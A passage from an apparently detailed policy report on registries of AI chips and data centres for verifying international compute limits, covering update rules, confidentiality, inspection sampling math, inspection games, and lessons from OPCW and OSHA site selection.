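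Other proposals are closer to a first step than a finished registry. Harack and colleagues recommend that states expand their tracking of AI chips and the equipment that makes them. One state can begin this alone and later extend it to others. Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to the agreement they propose, in which the United States and China first exchange confidential annual reports that include the locations and capacities of data centres. Other countries could then voluntarily report how many large data centres they have. Epoch AI already runs a public database, but its researchers have to work without declarations.

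| Design | Who enters the data | Who may see it | What triggers an update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft agreement | Operators report to their state, which files the register | Technical Body, United States and China | Every 90 days; planned transfers; destruction of chips; training runs above 10²² FLOP |
| Chip-owner directory | Monitored factories, then each holder | Governments that check compliance | First sale, resale or damage |
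| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip producers, sellers and resellers | Presumably the participating governments | Each transfer |
| National chip tracking | Each state | The state and partners it trusts | Up to each state |
| US–China exchange | The two governments | The two governments, in confidence | Every year |
| Epoch AI's database | Its researchers | Everyone | New images, permits or company statements |

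### Updating by calendar and by event

A calendar update is due on a fixed date even if nothing has changed, and an event update is due when something happens, such as a sale, a move or the start of a training run. The draft agreement uses both, while Shavit and Belfield rely on event updates, with random checks to find unreported events.

Updates due on fixed dates are easy to enforce because the registry's staff can see the day after the deadline who has not filed. The operator must recount its chips each time, even if none have moved. If updates are due every 90 days, an inspector who checks the registry on a random day will find information that is on average 45 days old, plus the time taken to prepare and process the filing.

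Calendar updates can also miss a change completely if it begins and ends between two filings, as Pinder Labs' sixty-day run could. An operator could lend out a thousand chips the day after one filing and get them back the day before the next, and both filings would be accurate.

Quarry Road's entry was true on 31 March. Under the 90-day rule alone, its next entry would be due on 29 June, so if the 4,000 chips left on 3 June, the registry would be wrong for 26 days. Under the 14-day rule, the Technical Body would know about the move by 20 May, and an inspector due in mid-June could expect to find 12,000 chips.

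The burden of event updates depends on how often reportable events occur. Between Epoch AI's March and May figures, Abilene added more than 4,000 H100-equivalents a day. At a site growing that fast, the Technical Body would have to approve deliveries almost continuously, unless it let operators combine them in one notice. Training runs could be an even greater burden. All the chips at Quarry Road, working at the pace of the declared run, would reach 10²² FLOP in about 17 minutes, so almost any serious training job there would need approval in advance. A report filed after the run would be too late for an inspector who wanted to observe it.

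Event updates also make it hard to tell whether an unchanged entry is still correct or whether nobody has reported a change. A chain of custody reduces this problem for sales. The seller remains responsible for the chips until it reports the transfer, so it has good reason to file promptly, and the registry can compare its report with the buyer's. This helps less when an operator moves its own chips from one hall to another, because no second company has a reason to report the move.

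The two kinds of update work best together, because staff can compare them. Quarry Road had 16,000 chips in March and gave notice that 4,000 would leave, so the June filing should show 12,000. If it shows 11,000, a thousand chips are unaccounted for and somebody should go and look. The comparison catches an operator who forgets to report a move in one of the updates. A dishonest operator can still hide a move by leaving it out of both, but has to put a false number in writing to do so.

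Some changes would be missed by both kinds of update under the draft agreement. If Pinder Labs moved out of Quarry Road and another company took over the same chips, no chip would have moved, and the 90-day register has no required field for the tenant. The new tenant would have to report any large training run, but if it only ran finished models, it might never appear in the registry. Monitoring at the site would have to detect the change.

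### Secrecy, security and old chips

Companies could object that a registry exposes their plans. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information, so they would require the Technical Body to keep commercial and state secrets confidential and would bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility. More sensitive sites, such as military ones, could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. They cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

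These protections apply mainly to the office and its inspectors. The draft also requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives, including the registers, to the US and Chinese governments without filtering. This lets each government check the other's compliance for itself. But even a US developer that fully trusts the international office might fear that the Chinese government would share its details with a Chinese competitor, and a Chinese developer could have the same fear about the US government.

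Cryptography could help with part of this. Shavit proposes that developers initially hand over hashes of their training records. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone alters them. Harack and colleagues rely on similar codes, which they call cryptographic commitments. In a registry, Brackwater could file a hash of each chip's record and disclose only the records that an inspector selects. The inspector could then be sure that Brackwater had not rewritten those records after hearing of the inspection. However, nobody could use the hashed list to pick out the largest sites or those in a particular region.

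A central list also creates security risks beyond the espionage that Sastry and colleagues warned about. Quarry Road's chips are worth about $500 million at the 2025 price, and a thief who saw the site's entry would know which hall they are in. A hostile state could use the full register to pick targets for sabotage or missile strikes.

The draft agreement offers little reassurance here, because its proposers consider this vulnerability partly useful. They argue that chips in a few known places are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. As a last resort, the agreement would allow its members to sabotage or bomb the sites of a state that was building superintelligence. A state that knows this has less reason to try building it, but it might also be reluctant to join the agreement, or be tempted to leave its most valuable site off the list.

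A hostile state can find the biggest data centres without a register. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the press has reported on many of the largest. An attacker would learn much more from a register about the thousands of smaller clusters, where inspectors also depend most on declarations. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable risk in the 1991 START I treaty, agreeing to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic arms, but they kept that exchange classified.

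Military computing may need a different arrangement. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor even after the owner moved them to an undisclosed location. The registry could list such a cluster's chips and serial numbers but not its current address. Inspectors could not make surprise visits, so they would have to rely on the monitoring equipment.

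Chips sold before a registry begins are the hardest to account for. Some may never be found, so Shavit accepts that the scheme cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to run on the missing chips. He expects older chips to matter less as newer ones become faster. Belfield likewise argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation is out of date within months or years.

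Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is more than six times the number at Quarry Road. They would therefore require owners to declare old chips and search sales records from the past few years. Governments could also pay owners to hand chips over or house them in monitored facilities. They think voluntary registration would not be enough, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back.

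The disagreement arises partly because the registries are meant to enforce different rules. Belfield is concerned with the largest training runs of the day, which need huge numbers of recent chips, so a registry of new chips could cover most of them within a few years. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer with a hidden stock of H100s could train a model in 2028 that would have needed nine times as many chips in 2026. The old chips would therefore become more dangerous even as they fell further behind the newest ones.

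## How many sites and chips must be inspected, and how are they picked?

Even a complete registry would list more sites than inspectors could visit in a year, so they can only inspect a sample. They can use probability theory to calculate how large the sample must be, and game theory to choose sites when operators are trying to predict the choice. Most of the relevant game theory comes from arms control rather than AI.

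### Simple random sampling

In simple random sampling, every site on the list has the same chance of a visit. Suppose the list has N sites, d of them are in violation, and inspectors visit n. The chance that they find at least one violator is:

detection probability = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites out of N, and C(N − d, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites that all comply. The fraction is therefore the chance that every visit goes to a compliant site.

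If 10 of the 200 sites on a list are violators, visiting 20 sites at random gives inspectors about a 66 percent chance of detecting at least one violator. They need 41 visits to reach 90 percent. These figures depend heavily on the number of violators.

| Violators among 200 sites | Detection probability with 20 visits | Visits needed for 90 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 180 |
| 2 | 19% | 137 |
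| 5 | 41% | 74 |
| 10 | 66% | 41 |
| 20 | 89% | 21 |

A modest round of random visits can show that violations are uncommon, but not that there are none. If only one of the 200 sites were in violation, inspectors would have to visit 180 of them to have a 90 percent chance of finding it.

The number of visits needed depends much more on the share of sites in violation than on the length of the list. If 100 of 2,000 sites (still 5 percent) are in violation, inspectors need 45 visits for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one violator, only four more than with 200 sites. A country with ten times as many sites therefore doesn't need ten times as many inspectors if the aim is only to detect violations at a 5 percent rate. But if only 10 of the 2,000 sites are in violation, 20 visits have only about a 10 percent chance of finding one.

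The formula does not determine whether 90 percent is the right target. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, a report on a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, treats the desired detection probability as a policy decision that helps determine the number of visits. Under its approach, negotiators also decide what risk of a false accusation they will accept.

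The formula assumes that a visit to a violating site always exposes the violation, which may not hold in practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment accusing three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors non-working replicas, with copied serial-number stickers, in place of servers already smuggled to China. If inspectors recognise a violation only half the time, the 66 percent in the example falls to about 40 percent.

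The 66 percent is the inspectors' chance of catching at least one violator. A single government that cheats at all ten sites faces that risk. But each site has a 20 in 200 chance of a visit, so if ten unconnected companies each cheat at one site, each company's risk is only 10 percent.

### Strata and capacity

Simple random sampling needs little from the registry beyond a site number and an address. If the other fields are reliable, inspectors can use them to allocate their visits better. In stratified sampling, they divide the list into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each.

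The most obvious way to divide the list is by size, which relies on the declared chip count or power. Suppose a rule bans training runs so large that only the 40 biggest of the 200 sites could complete one, and two of those 40 are breaking it. If inspectors picked 20 sites at random from the whole list, they would have a 19 percent chance of catching at least one violator. If they picked the 20 from the 40 biggest, the chance would be 76 percent.

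Inspectors would be unwise to ignore the other 160 sites, since an operator might link several of them for one run. If they made 16 visits to big sites and 4 to small ones, they would still have a 65 percent chance of catching at least one of the two violators, and each small site would have a 2.5 percent chance of a visit.

Large sites are also easier to find and observe from outside, so inspectors can trust the list more for them than for small sites.

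Inspectors can stratify the sample by owner, using the chip-owner field. If they simply draw 20 sites at random from 200, an owner with five sites has a 59 percent chance of getting no visit. Reserving one visit for each owner would prevent this. But an owner that knows it will get exactly one visit a year can do what it likes once the inspectors have left, so the number of visits should vary.

Inspectors need only a site's address to stratify by country. Governments may want this for political reasons, to show that inspectors treat every country alike. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, uses a random scheme in which a country's chance of selection depends partly on how many inspectable facilities it has declared, according to Sengupta and Hassan's *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018).

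Inspectors can also skip the strata and make each site's chance of a visit proportional to its declared capacity. Suppose the 200 sites hold 2 million chips in total and inspectors make 20 visits. Quarry Road, with 16,000 chips, would have a 16 percent chance of a visit, compared with 10 percent in a simple draw. A site with 4,000 chips would have a 4 percent chance, and one with 100,000 would be certain of a visit.

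If inspectors check a fixed number of chips per visit, this method gives every chip on the list about the same chance of being checked, except at sites so large that a visit is certain. For example, Quarry Road has a 16 percent chance of being visited. If inspectors check 100 of its 16,000 chips when they visit, each chip's overall chance of being checked is one in a thousand. The site with 4,000 chips is less likely to be visited, but each chip there is more likely to be picked during a visit, so its overall chance is also one in a thousand.

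The drawback is that operators supply the numbers that determine their chances of being inspected. If Brackwater declared only 8,000 of its 16,000 chips, it would roughly halve its chance of a visit. Inspectors would do better to use the electricity supplier's power figure, where they have one.

### Risk scores

A risk score combines several fields into one number meant to estimate how likely a site is to be violating the rules. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that US officials or accredited auditors choose sites for inspection by risk level and compliance history. They consider on-site visits too costly to be routine and would reserve them mainly for high-risk exports.

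With a full registry, inspectors could score each site on its tenant's identity, its address, late filings, recent or planned moves, and any mismatch between chips and power. Quarry Road might get points for its new tenant and for the 4,000 chips due to leave in June, but none for its power figure, which fits the declared chip count. If nobody has updated the tenant field, a site's score could reflect its previous tenant.

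Choosing sites by score makes good use of scarce visits as long as operators don't adapt to the scores. Suppose the inspectorate ranks all 200 sites and always visits the top 20. The site in 21st place has no chance of a visit, and its operator may be able to work that out. Export authorities publish lists of warning signs so that honest companies know what to look for, and operators can tell each other which sites have been inspected. A company that understood the score could file on time, keep its power figures consistent, and put the forbidden work in its lowest-ranked hall.

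An inspectorate that visits only high-scoring sites might not notice for years that its scoring is flawed. It would find violations only at those sites, which would seem to confirm that the score worked. A few random visits to low-scoring sites are the simplest way to test the score.

Those random visits also give lower-scoring sites some chance of being inspected. If the inspectorate used 12 of its 20 visits on the highest-scoring sites and drew the other 8 by lot from the remaining 188, each of those 188 would have about a 4 percent chance of a visit. Whether that would deter a violator depends on what the violator stands to gain or lose.

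### Inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model of this situation. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines it as one in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping to a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. The aim is to find the best inspection scheme, ideally one that makes the other party comply. The field grew out of arms-control studies in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes its later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

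Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport to explain why inspections should be random. If inspectors check everybody, all passengers buy tickets and the checks waste money. If inspectors then stop checking, passengers stop paying, and checks become worthwhile again. Since neither plan is stable, inspectors do best to check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. At that rate, a passenger expects to pay the same amount with or without a ticket. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors should check one passenger in twenty.

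Munich's actual rate of checks was close to this, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks were less random than the model assumed.

In the arms-control version, a state complies if the detection probability is greater than

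gain / (gain + penalty)

where the gain is what it gets from an undetected violation and the penalty is what it loses if caught. If the two are equal, inspectors need a detection probability above 50 percent. In the 200-site example, a company that cheats at one site faces a 10 percent risk, which deters it only if the penalty is more than nine times the gain. For the low-scoring sites with their 4 percent, it would have to be more than about 22 times. A government with all ten violating sites faces 66 percent, and a penalty of just over half the gain would be enough. These figures also show why a regulator with few inspectors might want large fines, although it can be hard to put a price on what a developer gains from a forbidden model.

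#### Unequal chances

A violator can gain more from some sites than from others, and the best probability of inspecting each site depends on that gain. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) models one inspector and one opponent who controls several sites and can violate at no more than one. The inspector divides a limited amount of effort among the sites, and each site's share can be read as its chance of a visit.

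This small example follows their solution. The violator has four sites and would gain 8, 5, 3 or 1 units from cheating at them if they went uninspected. The violator loses 10 units when inspected, and the inspector can make one visit. Each cell shows the chance of a visit, followed by the violator's average gain.

| Site | Gain if nobody comes | Always visit the riskiest site | Equal chances | Deutsch and colleagues' solution |
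| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 100%: −2 | 25%: 5.5 | 60%: 2 |
| B | 5 | 0%: 5 | 25%: 2.5 | 30%: 2 |
| C | 3 | 0%: 3 | 25%: 0.5 | 10%: 2 |
| D | 1 | 0%: 1 | 25%: −1.5 | 0%: 1 |

If the inspector always goes to site A, the violator uses site B and gains 5. Giving every site an equal chance of inspection is slightly worse for the inspector, because the violator can then gain 5.5 at site A. With the unequal chances in the last column, the violator can't gain more than 2 at any site, even if it knows all the percentages, because it still doesn't know where the inspector will go on the day.

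One visit is too few to deter cheating, because the violator still expects to gain from it. Deterring it at every site takes slightly more visits than the sum of the sites' gain-to-penalty ratios, which is 1.7 here. The inspector could then visit the four sites with probabilities just above 80, 50, 30 and 10 percent, and cheating at any of them would bring an expected loss.

Deutsch and colleagues also found that extra inspection effort can leave the inspector worse off. As the inspector protects the most attractive sites better, the violator begins to use others that were not worth the trouble before, where violations may do more harm or be harder to catch. This happens only while the inspector still has too little effort to deter violations completely.

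To use the solution, the inspector has to know how much a violator would gain by cheating at each site, and would estimate this mostly from the registry's figures for chips, connections and tenants. Site D gets no visits because cheating there would gain only 1 unit. If its operator had installed more chips since the last declaration, the true gain might be 6, and site D would become the violator's best choice. A sensible inspectorate would therefore give every site at least a small chance of a visit, even if the model gives it none.

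#### Announcing the plan

Inspectors should probably publish these chances and keep the names of the chosen sites secret. Avenhaus gives a reason for this. If inspections sometimes raise false alarms, which harm both sides, an inspector who trusts the other party to comply would rather not inspect. Once the other party realises this, it has a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that compliance can be stable if the inspector commits to inspecting and credibly announces in advance how strict the test will be.

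A compute inspectorate could, for example, announce that every large site has a 40 percent chance of a visit this year, and pick the sites by lot. It would have many false alarms, since any chip moved since the last filing could cause one.

Inspectors would also have to choose between many short visits and a few long ones. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, find that the better choice depends on how the chance of detection grows with effort. If each extra day adds less to that chance than the day before, inspectors should spread their time over all the parties they inspect. If each extra day adds more, they should concentrate on one party chosen at random.

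Serial-number checks belong to the first case, because checking the first few dozen chips reveals most large discrepancies. Checking the records of a training run may be closer to the second, since an inspector who leaves before understanding them learns very little. Avenhaus and Kilgour also warn that fixed rules for dividing inspection effort can waste much of it, which is a reason to be careful with quotas for each country.

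### Choosing chips within a site

Inspectors at a site must also decide how many chips to check. Quarry Road lists 16,000 serial numbers, and checking every one would take a long time. The formula for sites also works for chips, with N as the number of chips on the list and d as the number missing.

If someone had secretly removed 4,000 chips from the hall, inspectors would need to look for only nine randomly chosen serial numbers to have a 90 percent chance of finding one missing. They would need to look for 36 if 1,000 chips were missing, about 230 if 160 were missing, and more than 2,100 if only 16 were missing. Inspectors can therefore detect the sale of a large part of a hall in a short visit, but they would probably miss the theft of one or two servers.

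Inspectors must draw chip numbers from the registry and then ask to see those chips. If they walked along the racks and checked the chips they came across, every number might be in the registry even though thousands of registered chips were elsewhere. Walking the racks can help find chips that are in the hall but not in the registry, though inspectors may already suspect these from the power reading.

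Timing also matters, because a violation can be over before inspectors arrive. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities*, study stores of many identical items, which closely resemble a hall of chips. In their model, inspectors must detect a violation within a critical time. For Pinder Labs' run, that deadline might fall at some point within its sixty days.

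### Shavit's equation

Finding a chip in its place doesn't show what it has been doing. Shavit therefore calculates how many chips inspectors must examine to catch a forbidden training run from the fingerprints that the chips have saved. The number for each round of sampling is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

The table explains the equation's symbols and gives two sets of values, one for Quarry Road and one from Shavit's own estimate for the whole world.

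| Symbol | Meaning | Quarry Road | Worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run in FLOP | 10²⁵ | About 10²⁵ |
| a | FLOP per chip per day | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| C | Chips in the pool | 16,000 | 10 million |
| T | Length of the run in days | 30 | 30 |
| Tₘ | Days between rounds of sampling | 30 | 30 |
| f | Fingerprints saved per chip per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
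| s | Chips to sample in each round | 9 | About 19,000 |

To finish 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, an operator needs at least H / (a × T) chips, or about 3,860 H100s, which is 24 percent of the hall. Each chip saves a fingerprint at random times, on average every ten days, so about 95 percent of the chips in the run will have saved at least one. Each chip that inspectors sample therefore has a 23 percent chance of containing evidence. If they sample nine chips, the chance that none contains evidence is below 10 percent.

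The same run is much harder to find if it could be anywhere in the world. Shavit considers this case because a government could split a run among several companies, so that each used only a small fraction of its chips. An international inspectorate would then have to treat all chips as one pool. Shavit assumes a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. About 1,300 of them could complete the run in a month, so inspectors would need about 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

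#### The assumptions

Some of Shavit's assumptions make inspection look harder than it would be. He assumes that every chip runs at its full rated speed and that no efficiency is lost when thousands of chips share a job. Real runs are less efficient and need more chips, which makes them easier to catch.

Other assumptions make inspection look easier. The calculation assumes that inspectors can tell whether anyone has tampered with a chip, and that one fingerprint is enough to prove a violation. Both depend on features that chipmakers would have to build in and on methods that Shavit lists as open problems. The calculation also guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice H, because a fingerprint from the first half of such a run shows training that was still within the limit. To catch all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP with the same confidence, inspectors would have to halve H and take about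 twice as many samples.

Shavit also checked whether an operator could avoid detection by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. With fewer chips, the run takes longer and inspectors get more rounds of sampling, so the chance of detection falls by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time leaves that chance the same or raises it.

#### What newer hardware changes

For a large pool, the number of samples inspectors need is roughly proportional to the pool's total computing power (the number of chips times their speed) divided by the size of the run. Shavit's 10 million fast chips are equivalent to about 30 million H100s. Abilene had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, nearly 2 percent of that total. If the world's total reached 60 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would need twice as many samples to find a run of the same size, whether the growth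 came from more chips or faster ones.

The number format also affects the sample size. Shavit counts 16-bit operations, but an H100 can do almost twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. A developer who trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would need about half as many chips for the same FLOP, so the required sample would again double.

The largest runs have grown as well, which helps inspectors. Using Shavit's figure for the worldwide chip stock, five inspectors could catch a run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) with about 4,600 samples a year. Enforcing the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2.3 million samples a year and 2,300 inspectors. Shavit expected sampling to remain practical for runs near the frontier, and on these figures he seems to have been right. Sampling becomes much less practical if governments want to stop smaller runs because better algorithms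 have made them dangerous.

Taking chips away for examination may also be harder than Shavit expected. He noted that chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove, but a rack of 72 closely connected chips is probably harder to take apart. Avellar and Grunewald argue that occasional removals would not burden owners much, since data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which about 0.45 percent needed replacement each year. Shavit's 232,000 samples would be 2.3 percent of the world's chips, about five times that rate, so inspectors would probably have to examine most of them on site.

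### Missing and outdated entries

All these formulas, and Shavit's equation, assume that the list is complete and current. If five of the ten violators in the 200-site example are not on the list, inspectors who visit 20 sites have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one violator, but if they don't know about the omissions, they will believe the chance is 66 percent. If all ten are missing, the chance is zero, even if inspectors visit every site on the list.

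Even a complete list would mislead inspectors between updates. If they went to Quarry Road in mid-June with nine serial numbers drawn from the March list, they would probably find two or three of those chips missing, because a quarter of the listed chips had left in the planned move.

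## How do existing inspectorates pick sites from declarations?

Inspectors in other fields have long worked from lists that are months or years old. The international chemical-weapons inspectorate, the US workplace-safety agency and the IAEA all choose sites partly from what operators and governments tell them. None of this evidence concerns AI, but it shows how inspectorates combine random selection with risk scores, and how often declarations are unreliable.

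### Chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states. It inspects civilian chemical plants as well as weapons sites, because some plants could make poison gas or its ingredients. The treaty lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Plants that make other organic chemicals in large amounts belong to a fourth group, "other chemical production facilities", which is by far the largest.

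At the end of 2024, the OPCW (2025) had declarations for 4,617 of these facilities, of which 4,441 were above the threshold for inspection. Its inspectors visited 137 that year, or 3 percent. At that pace they would need 32 years to visit all 4,441 once. They visited a much larger share of the sites that handle more dangerous chemicals, 39 percent for Schedule 1 and 18 percent for Schedule 2. Total industry inspections were 241 a year until 2019, fell to about 80 during the pandemic and recovered to 200 by 2024.

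#### The selection rule

The treaty requires the choice among the "other" facilities to be random, but also to take account of geography and what the OPCW knows about each site. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out a rule that meets both requirements. Staff first score each site for its relevance to the treaty by combining five weights.

| Feature of the site | Weight |
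| --- | --- |
| Plants making the relevant chemicals | The number of plants |
| Yearly production | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for less or more |
| Products containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 7 if there are any; 1 if not |
| Type of product | 1, 3 or 7 |
| Last inspection | 1 if none in the past ten years; otherwise 0.1 for each year since |

The third weight is high because nerve agents contain phosphorus and mustard gas contains sulphur. Most of the score therefore measures what a plant could make if its owner misused it. All the information except the date of the last inspection comes from the declarations. The OPCW designed the rule so that states would not have to declare anything more.

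Staff then sort each country's uninspected sites into thirds by score. The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. A fourth pool holds the sites inspectors have already visited. The OPCW sets aside some visits for that pool. It divides the rest in fixed shares of 85 percent for pool A, 10 percent for pool B and 5 percent for pool C, so even the least relevant plant has some chance of a visit.

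Within each pool, the draw is random but weighted. A country gets geographical points equal to one plus half the square root of its number of sites in the pool. It also gets technical points, calculated the same way but with the sum of its sites' scores in place of the number of sites. The two kinds of points count equally towards the country's chance in each draw. Within the country, every site gets an equal part of the geographical share, while the technical share goes mostly to sites with high scores.

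The square root gives a site a better chance of selection if its country has few sites. A country with 4 sites in a pool gets 2 geographical points, and one with 400 sites gets 11. The second country has 100 times as many sites but only 5.5 times as many points, so on this half of the calculation each of its sites is about 18 times less likely to be selected.

The treaty also limits visits to two a year at any one site. Each country's yearly limit is three visits plus 5 percent of the number of Schedule 3 and "other" sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 sites. If it had 1,000, inspectors could visit at most one in fifty each year, even if more of them looked suspicious.

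#### How well the rule aims

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) compares the visits planned for 2022 with the list of inspectable sites. Sites scoring 100 or more made up 22 percent of the list and 40 percent of the planned visits. That is a clear improvement on a simple random draw, but the OPCW had expected 54 percent when it introduced the rule.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the pools. Within pool A, the score made little difference. Sites with scores below 10 were 14 percent of that pool but received 25 percent of its visits, so the draw favoured them. This is probably because staff form the pools country by country. They put the highest-scoring third of a small country's plants into pool A even if all its plants have low scores, and the geographical points then make those plants more likely to be drawn than plants in large countries.

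This is partly a result of seeking political balance. The member states want at least half of the countries with inspectable sites, and if possible 60 percent, to receive a visit each year. The 2022 plan covered 42 of 79 countries, or 53 percent. This target will become harder to meet by inspecting sites for the first time, because three-quarters of the countries have few or no uninspected sites left, while four or five will still have many.

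The rule also makes it easier for a site's operator to guess that inspectors won't return soon. A visit cuts the site's score to a tenth of its former value in the following year. In 2019, after some states complained that inspectors were returning too often, the OPCW changed the method to make quick repeat visits even rarer. The years after a visit would be the safest time for an operator to carry out prohibited activity, although inspectors could still return.

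#### What poor declarations cost

States have to update their lists within 90 days of the end of each year, so the deadline is usually 31 March. For the 2022 inspections, staff selected sites from the declarations they held on 5 November 2021, most of which described 2020. An inspector who arrived in December 2022 was therefore working from information about a year that had ended almost two years earlier.

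According to the 2011 methodology, a late declaration may leave a state's sites out of the draw or lead staff to select them using old information. An incorrect one may send inspectors to a plant that they have no right or reason to inspect. This happened three times among the "other" facilities in 2024, or roughly once in 46 visits. A visit to one of these facilities takes about eight inspector-days on average, so the errors may have wasted about 25 inspector-days. The published figures don't show whether the entries were wrong from the start or had become outdated.

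Smaller faults are far more common. After 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, the OPCW recommended that the state provide more information in its declarations. Another 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. A list can therefore direct inspectors to the right site nearly every time even if its descriptions of most sites are incomplete.

Late filing is common too. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 76 states met the deadline for their 2024 declarations, and 25 more filed during the following year. Some of those 25 were a day or two late, but Indonesia filed in August 2025, and Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, almost a year late.

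The effect of a late declaration depends on the date of the draw. If staff selected the 2026 sites in early November 2025, as they did in 2021 for 2022, Indonesia's declaration arrived in time but Kuwait's came too late, and the draw either used an older list for Kuwait or left out its sites. Of the states that eventually updated their lists of "other" facilities for 2024, only Kuwait would have missed a November draw. A gap of several months between the deadline and the draw gives late states time to submit their declarations, but it also makes the other states' information older.

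The OPCW's worst data problem is with shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, for which it compares the declarations of exporting and importing states. In 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold (70 percent) showed discrepancies. These need not be violations, since the two states keep separate records and can easily make clerical errors. But discrepancies are so common that an inspectorate could hardly treat each one as a reason for a visit.

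A chip registry that compares sellers' and buyers' reports could have the same problem. Serial numbers should make these reports easier to match than reports of chemicals in tonnes, because both companies would list the same 16,000 numbers. The companies could still disagree about the transfer date or which hall received the chips.

### Workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses a different kind of declaration, a summary called Form 300A on which employers report how many of their workers were injured or fell ill during the year. Safety+Health's *OSHA updates data used for its Site-Specific Targeting Program* explains that workplaces with at least 250 employees must submit the form, as must those with 20 or more in certain high-hazard industries. Well over 300,000 workplaces file in a typical year.

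OSHA uses the forms in its Site-Specific Targeting programme, which covers workplaces outside construction with 20 or more employees. It draws sites for inspection from four lists.

| List | Data in the 2025 directive | Why inspectors go there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High injury rates | 2023 | The workplace appears dangerous |
| Rising injury rates | 2021 to 2023 | Conditions appear to be getting worse |
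| Low injury rates | 2023 | To check whether the reports are true |
| No report | 2023 | To stop employers from escaping inspection by not filing |

The low-rate list serves the same purpose as the random visits to low-scoring sites in a risk-scored compute registry. Because inspectors pick sites from both this list and the list of non-reporters, an employer can't count on avoiding inspection by leaving injuries off the form or by not sending it.

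#### The age of the figures

The data in OSHA's targeting programme are old by the time each new round begins. The U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA Launches Program to Target High Injury and Illness Rates* (2018) announced in October 2018 that inspectors would use injury data for 2016. Employers had until 15 December 2017 to submit those data, nearly a year after the period they covered, and the announcement came about ten months after that deadline.

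In 2020 OSHA added a list of workplaces with rising rates, which the U.S. Department of Labor (2020) described as a new targeting category. The list uses three years of forms, so a single bad year is less likely to bring an inspection, but some of the information is even older.

The National Law Review reports that OSHA released its latest directive on 8 April 2025. The newest data it used were from 2023, a year that had ended 15 months earlier. Until then, inspectors were using the February 2023 directive, whose high-rate, low-rate and non-responder lists were based on 2021 data. Those data were more than three years old by the time the directive was replaced, and a factory could have closed or replaced its dangerous machines in the meantime.

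Old injury data can still be useful, because the conditions that cause injuries often last for years. A foundry that was dangerous in 2021 has a fair chance of still being dangerous in 2024. OSHA can also enter a workplace for reasons that don't depend on the annual form, such as a worker's complaint or a fatal accident.

#### Missing and misleading reports

In a 2023 audit of OSHA's work on warehouses, the Labor Department's inspector general reported that more than half of the workplaces that had to file between 2016 and 2020 had not done so. OSHA also had trouble identifying those that had not filed. An agency needs another record of which employers exist before it can list the ones who have not reported, and a compute inspectorate would have the same difficulty with operators.

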